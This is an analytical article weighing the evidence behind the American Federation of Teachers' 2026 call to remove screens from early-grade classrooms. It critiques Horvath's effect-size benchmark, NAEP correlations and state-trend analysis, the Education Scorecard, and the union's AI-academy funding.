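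But the argument shows at most that technology is a poorer choice than some alternatives, not that it lowers learning. The larger figures also come from the same mixture of strong and weak studies. Few kindergartners could run a jigsaw lesson. Adam Sparks adds that teachers often don't have to choose, since they can use a device as part of explicit instruction or to start a discussion. For the early grades, the useful comparison is between the phonics app and what the teacher would otherwise have the same children do while she works with a small group.

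### Elizabeth Tipton's objections, and the burden of proof

Elizabeth Tipton, a Northwestern University statistician who considers herself an ed-tech skeptic, told Chalkbeat that Horvath's benchmark is wildly unrealistic. In well-designed studies both groups receive some kind of instruction, so most differences are small, and anything above zero would be encouraging.

Tipton also objects to the underlying studies. Education research includes a lot of poor work, and a good summary has to screen it out strictly. Horvath summarized summaries of studies, so he was two steps away from any child's test score. "We are so far from the original data," Tipton said, "we have no idea what we're studying at this point". A study that appears in several meta-analyses can also be counted several times. Hattie has defended including more studies, arguing that researchers should check whether quality changes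 the results before they exclude weaker work. That is reasonable if someone does check, but an overall average of 0.29 does not show whether the better studies found smaller effects.

Another difficulty is that some of the studies are old and the technology keeps changing. Horvath thinks this helps his case, because the average effect has barely moved. He told Hess that the first meta-analysis of digital technology in education, in 1977, found an effect of about 0.29, and that the average is still about 0.29 despite the arrival of personal computers and the internet. He suspects that human biology sets the limit. Another possibility is that researchers keep testing programs for a few weeks with tests they wrote themselves, which may produce similar results whatever the technology. A constant average also doesn't mean that all programs are equally good. Horn (2026), in *Hot Takes Blaming EdTech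 Lack Nuance*, criticized Horvath for lumping together studies of vastly different programs, and Horvath's own figures range from 0.12 for laptops to 0.52 for tutoring software.

Tipton's second objection also weakens the case for technology. If the studies are too poor to show harm, they are also too poor to show a benefit of 0.39 in the primary years, and a company that quotes the restored figures to sell tablets is making the same mistake as someone who uses the studies to show harm. The trials with young children are better evidence, and they found clear gains in narrow skills but little or no gain in broader skills on standardized tests.

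Horvath accepts that his evidence on cause and effect has limits, but says this is inevitable in social science and that people should consider the weight of the data and the coherence of the whole case. Several imperfect lines of evidence can add up to a strong case if they have different weaknesses and point the same way, which is how smoking research convinced doctors. Here, however, the pooled studies point the same way as the test scores only after the subtraction. Without it, one is positive and the other negative.

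Like Haidt, Horvath puts the burden of proof on the companies selling the products. He told Chalkbeat that the evidence comes much closer to showing harm than benefit. The burden of proof is a good reason to keep an untested app out of kindergarten, but it is a rule for deciding what to do when evidence is lacking, and it doesn't show that the app is harmful. Companies selling the better-tested reading and math apps can also point to randomized trials, at least for basic skills.

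### Heavy users and lower scores

The international correlations are large. On PISA, the test of fifteen-year-olds, students who use computers for more than six hours a day score 66 points lower than those who don't use them. Education Next's *A Latter-Day Luddite Pulls the Plug on EdTech*, a mostly admiring review of the book, reports that on the 2019 TIMSS, an international test of fourth and eighth graders, daily computer users scored 41 points lower in math and 51 lower in science than infrequent users. Horvath also cites PIRLS, the international reading test for fourth graders, and an American analysis that linked even modest daily use to weaker reading. None of these tests covers the early grades.

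Six hours a day on a computer would fill most of the school day, so students who report that much may be in unusual programs or may be counting games and messages. Education Next's reviewer, Carl Hendrick, warns that some of the international data combine different kinds of use. Adam Sparks describes an OECD analysis that separates them. Students who used devices for learning at school for one to five hours a day scored 20 points higher in math than those who did not use them at all, and most of the negative results concerned leisure use.

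Horvath argues that moderate computer use looked helpful because students unused to computers lost points to the new format when PISA moved from paper to computers. This mode effect could explain some of the moderate users' advantage. It is also a reason to doubt any online test's comparison of children who use computers with children who don't.

The correlation closest to the early grades comes from surveys of fourth graders who took the NAEP, a federal test. In a memo for the Reboot Foundation, *The 2019 NAEP Data on Technology and Achievement Outcomes*, Bouygues (2019) found that in 2017, students who said they used tablets in nearly every lesson scored an average of 14 points lower in reading than those who said they never did, a gap she equates with a full grade level. In 2019 the gap was 15 points.

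Low scores could also lead to heavy screen use. In a hypothetical class of 20, the five weakest readers average 195 points and the other fifteen average 225. The teacher gives the five a reading program on a tablet in every lesson, which raises their average to 200. In the survey that follows, these five report constant tablet use and the others report none. The heavy users score 25 points lower, even though the tablet helped them.

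Bouygues considered a similar possibility. The gap held across different kinds of schools, and she took this as a sign that students' needs were not the cause. She conceded that this did not fully account for differences in family background. But comparing schools cannot show which children in each classroom get the tablet. In the example, every school in the country could have the same gap.

Her memo contains a stronger reason for caution. The same survey asked fourth graders about laptops and desktops, and the answers look very different. These are the average reading scores for 2019:

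| How often students used the device in class | Tablet | Laptop or desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 224 | 205 |
| In some classes | 220 | 223 |
| In about half | 207 | 221 |
| In more than half | 206 | 220 |
| In all or almost all | 209 | 221 |

Children who never used a laptop or desktop scored 16 points lower than those who used one in nearly every class. Both this column and the tablet column probably reflect, in part, which children and schools used which device. If the tablet column were proof of harm, the laptop and desktop column would have to be proof of benefit. Some of the nine-year-olds may also have misunderstood the question, and the weakest readers would be the most likely to do so.

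Bouygues wrote that the data could not show causation. She also noticed that for many activities, the students who never used technology had the lowest scores, while those who used it a little did best. That pattern may also be misleading, but it hardly supports having no screens at all. Weingarten relied instead on Horvath's separate state-by-state analysis of NAEP scores.

### Task switching, and habits formed outside school

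In the third strand of the case, Horvath explains why screens might harm learning. Horvath says every task has its own set of rules and a region at the front of the brain can hold only one set at a time, so a student who moves between a worksheet and a video keeps swapping rules. Each swap takes about 0.15 seconds, causes errors while the two sets compete, and leaves weaker memories. Even a hundred swaps in a lesson would take only 15 seconds, so the errors, the weaker memories and the minutes spent on the video would matter much more than the delay.

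He then argues that students have learned to use screens in this way. He cites a survey of 8- to 18-year-olds who spent most of their screen time on games, videos, social media and music, and less than six hours a week on homework and schoolwork. In his view, students bring the same habit to lessons on a laptop.

This part of his argument has some support from other researchers. Willingham told Chalkbeat that distraction particularly concerns him because children with a Chromebook will leave the assignment for something more fun if they can. But much of the evidence comes from students older than those in the early grades. Horvath told senators that students are off task for up to 38 minutes of every hour on classroom devices, citing a 2014 study of unregulated laptop use in large lecture classes.

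Horvath compares a laptop in class to a jug of beer used to teach buoyancy, which would be a poor choice for alcoholics but no problem for people who don't drink. On this reasoning, a five-year-old with few digital habits should be at less risk than a teenager. But some children may pick up the habit at school, and Horvath says in his testimony that screens train attention badly. Many five-year-olds have also already watched a lot of videos on a tablet at home. A tablet locked to one program leaves little to switch to, and in his essay Horvath suggests either locking devices this way or keeping them in a computer lab. He excludes devices that only the teacher uses, so he doesn't object there to a picture book projected on the wall.

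Horvath's summary for the senators lists attention among the abilities that have declined, but the study of attention in his references found no decline. That study, whose title includes the words "better test performance," is the review of crossing-out tests that Willingham also used.

### The student-teacher relationship

Weingarten also said in her speech that "the student-teacher relationship produces one of the largest effects in educational research." She named no source, but Education Next uses almost the same words in its summary of Horvath's book and gives an effect size of 0.57. In the book, Horvath uses this finding to argue that a machine cannot take a teacher's place because it cannot feel empathy.

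The claim is a fair reading of Hattie's rankings. Corwin's *Effect Sizes*, an earlier list, puts teacher-student relationships twelfth, at 0.72. A later version lowered the figure to 0.52 after adding a meta-analysis on outcomes such as working memory and self-control. But the ranking puts predictions and teaching methods on one scale. First place on the earlier list, at 1.44, goes to students' expectations and their reports of their own grades. Students who expect good grades tend to get them, which makes expectations a useful predictor, but a school cannot raise reading scores by that amount by telling children to expect more.

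In much of the research on relationships, researchers ask how well students and teachers get along and compare the answers with achievement. Warmth may well help a child learn, but a child who reads easily and behaves well is also easier to get along with. The same doubt about which causes which applies to tablets and reading scores, and it would be inconsistent to raise it for only one of them.

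Horvath's benchmark gives an odd result here too. Education Next reports an effect of 0.52 for intelligent tutoring systems, only slightly below the 0.57 for teacher-student relationships. Subtracting 0.42 from both, as the testimony does for technology, leaves 0.10 for the software and 0.15 for the relationships. Anyone who accepts the ranking as proof of the teacher's importance must also accept that tutoring software ranks almost as high.

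Five-year-olds need a teacher who knows them, regardless of Hattie's numbers. That need is an argument against screens in the early grades only if screens reduce the time children spend with their teacher. When tablets free a teacher to sit down with a few struggling readers, those children get more time with her.

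## Early 2026: what falling test scores can and cannot show

Horvath also told senators that states' NAEP scores had leveled off and then fallen once the states went digital. His written testimony does not contain this analysis. After people asked for the data, he published it in *When Correlation Repeats Across 50 States*, a post in his newsletter, The Digital Delusion. Weingarten used the analysis in her May speech and repeated some of the post's wording, including its description of a trajectory that shifted "often sharply" toward decline. The decline in scores is real, but the analysis cannot show that school technology caused it, and it is weaker evidence still about children below third grade.

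### A "digital inflection year" for each state

Horvath first assigned each state a "digital inflection year". No central record shows when technology became essential to each state's schools, so he chose the years himself. He looked for the first year in which a state required students to take routine tests on computers or take part in online instruction. Where no single policy marked the change, he used the year when most districts had moved their state tests to computers. For Utah, for example, he chose 2014, when the state introduced its first computer-adaptive test. Rogelberg (2026), in *American schools weren’t broken until Silicon Valley used a lie*, quotes him as saying that computers had been "just peripheral" until then, but that afterwards every school needed them for the test.

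He then renumbered the calendar so that each state's inflection year became year zero. The year 2012 is two years before the change in Utah, but might be four years before it in another state. He combined the states and compared the trends in NAEP scores before and after year zero. He dropped the outermost data points for Florida, which changed early, and Texas, which changed late, because no other states had data that far from year zero.

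He reported slopes of −1.45 points a year in math and −1.07 in reading for fourth graders, and −1.81 and −1.16 for eighth graders. He took the steeper eighth-grade slopes as a sign that more exposure does more harm, since older students use computers more at school. But the two reading slopes are close, and older students also spend more time on phones and social media.

Horvath does not say exactly what these slopes measure. If scores had fallen by 1.45 points a year, fourth graders would have lost about 7 points in math in five years. The national average fell by only 4 points between 2019 and 2024, a period that includes the pandemic, and had hardly changed in the four years before that. The figures make more sense as changes in the yearly rate. A state that went from gaining 1 point a year to losing 0.45 would have a change of −1.45, more than two thirds of which would come from gains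 that stopped. Readers who take the figure for a yearly loss will think scores fell much faster than they did.

Horvath left out the 2022 results to show that the pandemic was not responsible for the falling scores. This removes the test closest to the school closures but not the closures' later effects. Most of the fourth graders tested in 2024 had been in kindergarten when schools closed, and he does not mention leaving out their scores.

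The post also corrects his oral testimony, in which he spoke of "one-to-one" programs. The analysis covers what he calls "broader, statewide digital adoption". He says he misspoke slightly, but the difference is large, because a school can meet an online testing requirement with a few shared carts of laptops.

### What staggered dates can show

Horvath compares his method to research on seatbelt laws. Several states introduced these laws in 1984 and others adopted them later, while drivers everywhere were buying the same new cars. If deaths fell only where a law had taken effect, the law was the likely cause.

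That reasoning depends on comparing states that have changed with states that have not yet done so. The states must also change at dates far enough apart for a difference to appear, and nothing else that affects scores can change in each state at the same time as the policy. Horvath reports no comparison between states that had gone digital and states that had not. He follows the average state over time, so his slopes include the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

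An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that scores in every state rise by 1 point a year until 2013, when they reach 240. They then fall by 1 point a year because of something that happens nationwide, and technology has no effect at all. Three states put their tests online in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Lined up by those dates, their scores look like this:

| State and year of switch | 3 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | Year of switch | 1 year after | 2 years after | 3 years after |
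|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2013 | 237 | 238 | 239 | 240 | 239 | 238 | 237 |
| B, 2014 | 238 | 239 | 240 | 239 | 238 | 237 | 236 |
| C, 2015 | 239 | 240 | 239 | 238 | 237 | 236 | 235 |
| Average | 238 | 239 | 239.3 | 239 | 238 | 237 | 236 |

The average rises, levels off and then falls, much as Horvath describes, even though the switch had no effect on scores. A fourth state in the example goes online only in 2020. It scores 237 in 2016, the same as the other three, so going online cannot have lowered their scores. If the switch had been the cause, the fourth state's score would have kept rising to 243.

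The actual dates range from Florida's, the earliest, to Texas's, the latest, but many states switched within a few years of each other in the mid-2010s. Many gave their first online tests in spring 2015, when new exams based on the Common Core, a set of shared standards for reading and math, came into use. NAEP tests these subjects only about every two years, so it is hard to tell a state that switched in 2014 from one that switched in 2015 by their scores. Texas could be the most informative state because it switched so late, but Horvath does not report its scores separately. Scores that kept rising in Texas while they fell elsewhere would support his argument, and scores that fell at the same time as other states' would point to a national cause.

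Horvath also moved the inflection years by one or two years and found that his results hardly changed. He presents this as reassurance that small errors in the dates do not matter. But if scores fell because each state went digital, the break should be clearest with the right dates and less clear with the wrong ones. In the example, moving all three dates by a year would still produce a rise followed by a fall. One would expect the results to change this little if every state's scores had turned at about the same time for some other reason.

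Horvath accepts that he has not shown causation "in the strictest sense", but argues that a correlation becomes much more convincing when it recurs in different states, countries, grades and subjects. That would be true if the cases were independent, but American states share a federal education law and their children use the same phones and apps, so similar declines across the fifty states are not independent evidence.

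### Online tests and online lessons

Even with well-spaced dates and a comparison group, the analysis would mostly measure the effect of moving state tests online. A commenter on the post checked five states (Ohio, North Dakota, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Oregon) and found that the inflection year in each marked the start of online testing, not online teaching. Horvath's definition allows either, but in states without a clear policy date he relied on testing alone.

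Online tests gave schools a reason to buy computers, and teachers probably used them for lessons too, though how much must have varied a great deal. One school might bring out the laptops for two weeks each spring while another used them every day, and both would have the same inflection year. Federally required tests also begin only in third grade, so the inflection year is almost no guide to when a state's first graders began using tablets.

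The scores in the analysis come from NAEP, and a state's decision to put its own exam online did not change how its students took NAEP, so the reader's conclusion that the data show the effect of digital testing is not quite right either. But NAEP itself moved from paper to tablets in 2017.

### How NAEP moved to tablets

NCES, which runs NAEP, explained in a letter to Louisiana that it had assumed the switch would affect scores (a "mode effect"), and that scores from the two versions would not be comparable without proper linking (NCES, 2018). So in 2017 it gave part of the sample in each state the old paper test. NCES's *ED Response to OMB Passback*, a reply to questions from the White House budget office, describes this as a "bridge study" to measure the difference and, if necessary, adjust for it.

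According to NCES's *About the NAEP Reading Assessment*, all the sampled schools except the smallest used both the paper and tablet versions, but each student took only one. To link the years, NCES first compared the paper results from 2015 and 2017, using questions that appeared in both years, to see whether students had improved. It then aligned the 2017 tablet results with the 2017 paper results. Because the two groups of students were alike on average, NCES could attribute a gap between their scores to the tablet and remove it. If the paper group averaged 240 and the tablet group 236, for instance, NCES would add 4 points to the tablet scores.

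The National Assessment Governing Board (2018), which oversees NAEP, supported continuing the trend lines that began in the early 1990s. But Chalkbeat's *Did computer testing muddle this year’s NAEP results?* reported that one state's education chief had questioned the state-level comparisons and asked outside researchers to examine them. *The 2017 NAEP Results* (2018), a memo from Johns Hopkins University, called such comparisons with earlier years "not straightforward". An adjustment that is right for the average student may be too small in a state where few children had used a tablet, and too large in a state where most had.

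Horvath's analysis depends on state trends, yet his post does not mention NAEP's switch to tablets. He stresses that NAEP has kept the same scale since 1992, although he used mode effects to explain away favorable results on PISA. This omission is probably a minor flaw, much less serious than the lack of a comparison group. The adjusted national trend was essentially flat from 2015 to 2017, so the switch did not produce a visible drop. Any error in the adjustment should have favored states that had put their own tests online early, because their students had more practice, and this would have hidden some of the harm Horvath was looking for.

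### The Education Scorecard

On 13 May 2026, two weeks before Weingarten's speech, researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth released a new edition of the Education Scorecard, an annual report on achievement in US school districts. In her speech, Weingarten said the report "identifies the same correlation" as Horvath's analysis.

The official summary, *New Education Scorecard Finds “U-Shaped Recovery”* (Harvard Graduate School of Education, 2026), describes state test results from 2022 to 2025 for about 35 million students in grades 3 to 8, which the researchers converted to a common national scale. The underlying archive covers roughly 70 million students since 2009, according to *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds* (Donald, 2026). Twelve states are missing from this year's findings. *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (Turner, 2026)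 reports that some had recently changed their tests, and that in others, such as New York, too many families had opted out.

Scores had risen for more than two decades before 2013, when the researchers say a "learning recession" began. Sean Reardon, the Stanford professor who leads the archive, told Turner that the average fourth grader in 2013 had the math skills of the average sixth grader in 1990. No state has returned to its 2013 level.

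The pandemic explains only part of the decline, especially in reading. Reading scores fell as fast from 2017 to 2019, before the pandemic, as they did from 2019 to 2022. The official summary compares average losses per year, and the later period was a year longer, so its total loss was about 50% larger. The New York Times article *Why U.S. Test Scores Are in a 'Generation-Long Decline'* (2026) was therefore imprecise in saying that students lost as much ground in the earlier period as during the pandemic.

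AEI's *Education Scorecard Looks Beyond Recovery* notes that the pandemic caused much more of the decline in math than in reading, and that math scores began to recover soon afterwards. From 2022 to 2024 they rose as fast as they had before 2013. Even so, about 70 percent of districts scored lower in math in 2025 than in 2015, and 83 percent scored lower in reading. Reading scores fell by a full grade level in one district out of three.

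The summary names two likely causes, the weakening of test-based accountability and the rise of social media, but says it is unclear whether each lowered scores, or by how much. Its priorities for federal research are social media, early literacy reforms and absenteeism. It does not mention school laptops or tablets. The introduction to the full report, Education Scorecard's *From Learning Recession to Learning Recovery* (2026), lists cell phones, social media and absenteeism among the factors the researchers examined.

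Weingarten's statement is therefore misleading. The Scorecard and Horvath's analysis describe the same decline, but Horvath linked it to school technology, while the Scorecard's summary links it to accountability and social media. A listener would have thought that researchers at three leading universities had independently confirmed a link to classroom devices.

The evidence of decline is not fully independent either. Chalkbeat's *Tom Kane has tracked years of U.S. test scores* (2026), an article about the Harvard economist who helps lead the Scorecard, reports that the Scorecard's main trends come from NAEP, except for the change from 2024 to 2025. Two analyses based on the same NAEP scores can be expected to show the same decline.

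### Weaker accountability

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required states to test students and to intervene in schools that repeatedly missed their targets. It set a goal of having every student proficient by 2014, which proved impossible. The Obama administration began exempting states from parts of the law, and 38 states had waivers in the 2012–13 school year. In 2015 Congress replaced the law with one that let states intervene in far fewer schools.

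There is good evidence that the original pressure had raised scores. Brian Jacob, a University of Michigan economist who studied the law, says in *Why U.S. Test Scores Are in a ‘Generation-Long Decline’* that it "really did improve student achievement", though it was no cure-all. The gains were largest among low-performing students, the same group that has since lost the most. It is harder to show that easing the pressure brought scores down. Kane himself made this distinction in Schwartz (2026), in *The U.S. Is in a ‘Learning Recession.’ Is NCLB’s End to Blame?*

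The researchers compared states with and without waivers, the kind of comparison missing from Horvath's post. K-12 Dive reports that scores fell by similar amounts in both groups. This counts against the theory, although the researchers point out that accountability was also breaking down in states that still had to follow the law, because being labeled a failure meant little once nearly every school was about to be.

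Accountability alone does not easily explain two other facts. The old law had its clearest effects in math, but the most persistent decline has been in reading. Education Next's *Anxiety, Depression, Less Sleep … and Poor Academic Performance?* notes that scores also fell from about 2013 in Catholic schools, which the federal law did not directly affect.

The accountability theory is also awkward for the AFT. Weingarten proposes accountability systems that suit project-based learning, and if weaker pressure on test scores caused part of the decline, that change could risk lowering scores further.

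### Social media and phones

Social media use grew quickly in the same years. In surveys Turner cites, about a quarter of American teenagers said in 2014–15 that they were online "almost constantly", and nearly half said so by 2022. On international tests, students who spend seven or more hours a day on social media score below those who spend one to three. But students may also turn to their phones because they are struggling in school.

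An Italian study, which its researchers describe in After Babel's *Does Early Access to Social Media Harm Later Learning?*, deals with this problem better. It compared students who opened social media accounts earlier with similar students who opened them later. The researchers had test scores from before either group joined, so they could check whether the two groups' scores had followed the same trend. The early joiners later did worse in math and Italian, but not in English as a foreign language. This is closer to the seatbelt comparison than Horvath's analysis is, since at any given time some of the students had joined and others had not.

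Phone bans in schools have had only small effects on scores. Kane argues in Brangham's *What's behind the decade-long 'learning recession' for American students* that social media must therefore do most of its damage outside school, through lost sleep, missed homework and less reading. If he is right, taking tablets out of classrooms would not address the main problem.

Several patterns don't fit the theory well, though. Low achievers' scores fell the most, but Education Next says that middle-class girls were at first the heaviest users of phones and social media. Techno Sapiens' *Are kids test scores really declining* points out that scores fell in at least two PISA subjects in only 29 of 63 countries between 2012 and 2022, although phones spread nearly everywhere. In the US, fifteen-year-olds' scores fell in math but not in reading or science. Chalkbeat notes that scores have also fallen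 among younger children, few of whom use social media. Their general screen use has grown, however, so television and tablets at home could still have played a part.

### Standards and immigration

Some critics blame the Common Core. The Townhall opinion column *Education Scorecard Ignores Common Core Disaster* (2026) complains that the Scorecard barely mentions it. The timing is about right, since schools were adopting the standards in the early 2010s. The Common Core cannot explain why scores fell in other countries, but it is a particular problem for Horvath's method. Where a state's first Common Core test was also its first online test, his inflection year marks both changes, and his analysis cannot separate them.

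Immigration, which others blame for the decline, can explain very little of it. In Generation Tech's *Is Immigration Behind the Decline in Reading Scores?*, Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, found that the share of people under 18 who were born abroad rose from 3.37 percent in 2015 to 4.36 percent in 2024. Even if these children scored 40 points lower than others on NAEP, that increase would lower the average by only about 0.4 points. Her figures leave out American-born children whose parents speak another language at home, but the foreign-born share of adults also rose by only about 1 percentage point.

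### The case against school devices

Twenge thinks school devices and social media both contributed to the fall in scores, and wants elementary schools to stop handing out devices. Harry Feder, who directs FairTest, told K-12 Dive that scores fell as the iPhone, school tablets and Chromebooks arrived, and that test-based accountability never went away. FairTest criticizes standardized testing and has long opposed such accountability, so he has a reason to prefer another explanation, but he may still be right about the timing.

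The spread of school devices broadly coincides with the fall in scores. Education Next's *Logged In, Tuned Out* notes that neither the iPad nor the Chromebook existed on 1 January 2010, and that Apple had sold 4.5 million iPads to schools by 2013. But the US has about 50 million public school students, so most still had no school device when scores stopped rising. Either devices did a lot of harm quickly, or something else started the decline.

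The years after 2020 are a better test, because the number of devices grew so fast. In Education Week's survey, the share of educators reporting a device for every elementary student doubled within about a year. Twenge notes that reading scores fell at nearly the same rate from 2017 to 2019, 2019 to 2022, and 2022 to 2024. If the new devices were a main cause, the decline should have sped up. Math scores began rising again while those devices were still in use.

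The devices may still have done some harm. The recovery in math could have hidden it, because children were returning from closed schools and federal relief money was paying for tutoring. Some harm might also take years to appear. But the timing of the decline is weak evidence that school devices caused it, because the years when they spread fastest do not fit that explanation well.

### Which children spent their early grades with devices

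NAEP's regular tests begin in fourth grade and the Scorecard's data in third, so neither measures children in the early grades directly. A fourth grader's score does reflect what the child learned in kindergarten, however. If tablets in the early grades had set children back, the damage might appear in fourth grade a few years later. It therefore matters when each group of fourth graders passed through the early grades:

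| Fourth graders tested in | In kindergarten | In second grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2008–09 | 2010–11 |
| 2015 | 2010–11 | 2012–13 |
| 2019 | 2014–15 | 2016–17 |
| 2022 | 2017–18 | 2019–20 |
| 2024 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 |
| 2026 | 2021–22 | 2023–24 |

The first fourth graders tested after the 2013 peak started kindergarten in the year the iPad came out. They finished second grade in 2013, when schools were only beginning to buy tablets in large numbers. Few of them could have used a school tablet regularly before third grade, so devices in the early grades probably did not cause the first part of the decline.

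The same is true of older students. The last eighth graders tested before the pandemic, in 2019, had also started kindergarten in 2010. Their scores provide some evidence about laptops in middle school, or about phones, but very little about tablets in first grade. Horvath's steepest slopes are for eighth graders, most of whom belong to these older groups.

The fourth graders of 2019 are harder to judge. They were in the early grades from 2014 to 2017, when devices were spreading, but probably well under half of schools had a device for every child in those grades. Some of these children used tablets a great deal and others not at all. A national average cannot show whether the heavy users did worse, and nobody recorded which children they were.

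A more recent result gives some reason to doubt that devices in the early grades did great harm. The long-term version of NAEP tested nine-year-olds in 2025, most of whom had entered kindergarten in 2020 or 2021, just as schools were buying a device for nearly every child. American Experiment's *New test results show growth for 9 year olds* reports that their scores improved while thirteen-year-olds' scores stagnated. Most of the thirteen-year-olds had finished second grade before the pandemic. If tablets in kindergarten were a major cause of lower scores, one would expect the younger group to be doing worse. But the nine-year-olds who took the previous test had spent part of first or second grade at home during the closures, so the improvement may mainly be a recovery from the pandemic.

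The next regular NAEP results will have the same weakness. Whiteboard Advisors' *Nations Report Card on Track for 2026 NAEP* says that schools gave the tests between January and March 2026, with results expected in early 2027. Most of the fourth graders who took them entered kindergarten in 2021, and they are the first in the regular series to have spent kindergarten through second grade entirely after the pandemic surge in device purchases. They also missed much of prekindergarten when schools and childcare centers closed, and many learned to read under new state laws that require more phonics. Supporters of those laws will claim credit if scores rise, while a fall would give critics of tablets another correlation that can't separate the effect of screens from other causes.

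## May 2026: how the union came to its demand, and how it was received

In July 2025, less than a year before Weingarten asked schools to put away screens in the early grades, the AFT announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a center in New York City that would train teachers to use AI. The union accepted $23 million for it from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some AFT members objected at once. The union kept the academy, and Weingarten defended it in the speech where she called for the screen ban.

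### The academy and its critics in the union

Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000, according to Gecker (2025), in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*. The National Academy for AI Instruction was to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten nationwide, so the pledges came to less than $60 per teacher. Weingarten first met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in 2023. "We went to them — they didn't come to us," she said, adding that nobody else was offering to help. AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) called the partnership "strategic necessity, not blind trust".

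Under the agreement, educators design and lead the courses, and the union owns the materials. Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum, Sparks reported.

At a union workshop in San Antonio in September 2025, Gabriela Aguirre, a first-grade teacher, planned to use AI to make illustrated flashcards in English and Spanish. The May plan would still allow this if the children got the cards on paper. But her view of technology for first graders was nearly the opposite of the one her union's president took eight months later. Aguirre told Gecker that her students find everything boring next to video games and phones, and that if new technology can engage them, "you've just got to do that".

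The objections came from California, where representatives of the AFT's locals in Los Angeles and San Francisco voted on 17 September 2025 to oppose the $23 million. The union's state affiliate, CFT (2025), followed on 4 October. Its state council argued that the money created a "massive conflict of interest" and undermined teachers who were trying to keep untested AI tools out of their classrooms. The council barred CFT's staff and officers from taking part in company-funded AFT projects without approval from CFT's executive council, and asked the AFT to disclose its legal and financial ties to the companies. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), one of the council's sources, had found that neither the contracts nor a full account of the money was public.

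The complaint about secrecy seems fair. The fear that the money would silence the union looks weaker after May 2026, when Weingarten asked for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, a market her three funders would presumably like to enter. The screen ban probably costs them less. Companies that sell tablets and practice programs for small children have the most to lose from it.

### From unease to alarm

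When the academy opened, Weingarten told Education Week (2025) that humans must stay in charge and that AI should be a tool "used by educators, by the public, by kids". By the following May, she wanted no elementary student to use AI.

Weingarten (2026), in *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning*, a column published in June, traces the change to a conversation with Haidt, who was a guest of the AFT's book club. As Haidt described what phones and social media were doing to children, her unease "veered into outright alarm", which she called "my OMG moment". She then read research, talked with parents and educators, and looked at her own grandchildren's experiences. She does not date the conversation, but the union's magazine ran an excerpt from Haidt's book in its spring 2026 issue.

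Haidt's book is about teenagers with smartphones, so it can explain Weingarten's alarm but not why she singled out school tablets for six-year-olds. That focus probably came from Horvath. "The technology trap", a column by Weingarten that AFT (2026) published on 19 April, already contained the slogan "devices down, eyes up, hands on" and most of the May speech's evidence. Apart from pages on market size and on how many children own or use devices, the column links to only three sources: Horvath's post on state test scores, a review of his book, and one research preprint. Weingarten also repeated his claim that air conditioning does more for learning than a laptop for every student. That may be a reason to buy air conditioners first, but it doesn't show that laptops do harm.

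The April column contains no call for a screen ban at any age, so the demand seems to have taken shape in the five weeks before the speech. That spring, the Los Angeles school board voted to take devices away from its youngest students, and Weingarten cited the decision as a sign that her ideas were taking hold. Pressure from her own members may also have mattered, though she does not mention it. Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten said Newark Public Schools visit confirmed her fears about AI* (2026) describes a visit to an elementary school the day before the speech, too late to have shaped the plan.

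### The argument of the speech

Weingarten's case for the ban runs in four steps. Children are saturated with technology; their scores and attention have fallen; less technology can teach them better; so the youngest should have none at school. Most of what Weingarten cited for these steps concerns older children:

| Claim | Evidence in the speech | Who it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Children are saturated with technology | Smartphone ownership and time online | Ages 11 to 17 |
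| | Some school systems issue devices to every student | From age 5 |
| Scores have fallen | Horvath's analysis and the Education Scorecard | Grades 3 to 8 |
| Attention has fallen | A survey of 3,000 teachers | No age given |
| Less technology can teach better | Print, handwritten notes, student-teacher relationships | No age given |
| Other countries are turning back | Sweden, Italy and Estonia | Young children, in Estonia's case |

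Some of the figures are also old. Weingarten said that more than half of 11-year-olds have a smartphone, and her April column links that number to an NPR report from October 2019.

The Estonian example is the only research in the speech specifically about young children. Weingarten said it associated more screen time with weaker language skills, but did not say whether the children were using screens at home or at school. It is a correlation, like the link between devices and test scores. On the scores, she conceded that "Correlation is not causation", but added in the same sentence that Horvath had found the pattern across states, countries, grades, subjects and years. A listener could easily take that consistency as an answer to the concession, but it does not establish causation.

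Even if every claim about older students is right, that doesn't explain why the youngest should have the strictest rule. Weingarten wanted to keep AI out of elementary schools partly so that children would build relationships and persistence, but she gave no reason for drawing the line on screens after second grade. Most of her evidence was about teenagers, who would keep their laptops, and she offered the least evidence about the children who would face the strictest limits.

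That can still be sensible policy. A sixteen-year-old needs a computer to write and revise a long essay, but a six-year-old who is learning to hold a pencil loses much less without one. If devices bring young children little benefit, a modest risk may be enough to justify removing them. This argument does not depend on the fall in national scores, and Weingarten's case would have been stronger if she had made it.

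### A "huge experiment on kids"

Instead, she said classroom technology had been "a huge experiment on kids, and experiments can go wrong". In an exchange published in *We're Finally Starting to Ask the Right Questions About Ed Tech* (Hess, 2026), Jal Mehta of Harvard University similarly called unregulated social media a "massive experiment" and hoped that schools would apply its lessons to AI.

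The word suggests that somebody should have asked permission. Researchers who want to test a treatment on children normally need their parents' consent, while a district can hand out tablets without it. Jones and Beam report that some parents have tried to opt their children out of classroom software and others have sued companies such as i-Ready and IXL for using children's data without parental consent. The complaint about data is persuasive. But schools also change their reading curriculum without asking each family, and a bad curriculum could harm a first grader more than a few minutes a day on a Chromebook.

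In another respect, the word "experiment" is too generous, because a proper experiment has a comparison group and measured results. Peru's laptop program had both, but American districts mostly bought devices for everyone at about the same time. They exposed children to the risks of an experiment without learning what effect the devices had. This weakens both the union's case and the companies', since without a comparison group it is as hard to show that the devices did harm as that they helped.

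Calling screen use an experiment also places the burden of proof on those who want to continue it. But by 2026 most districts gave every kindergartner a device, so a ban was the change from normal practice. Removing tablets from every school in a state in the same month would also be an experiment without a control group, and nobody would have asked the parents of children who were doing well with a reading program.

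Removing tablets is the less risky of the two experiments, because generations of children learned to read without them and a school that regrets its decision can bring them back. But removal could cause problems that older classrooms did not have. Many teachers now use tablets to occupy most of the class while they work with a few children, and in third grade the state tests are on computers.

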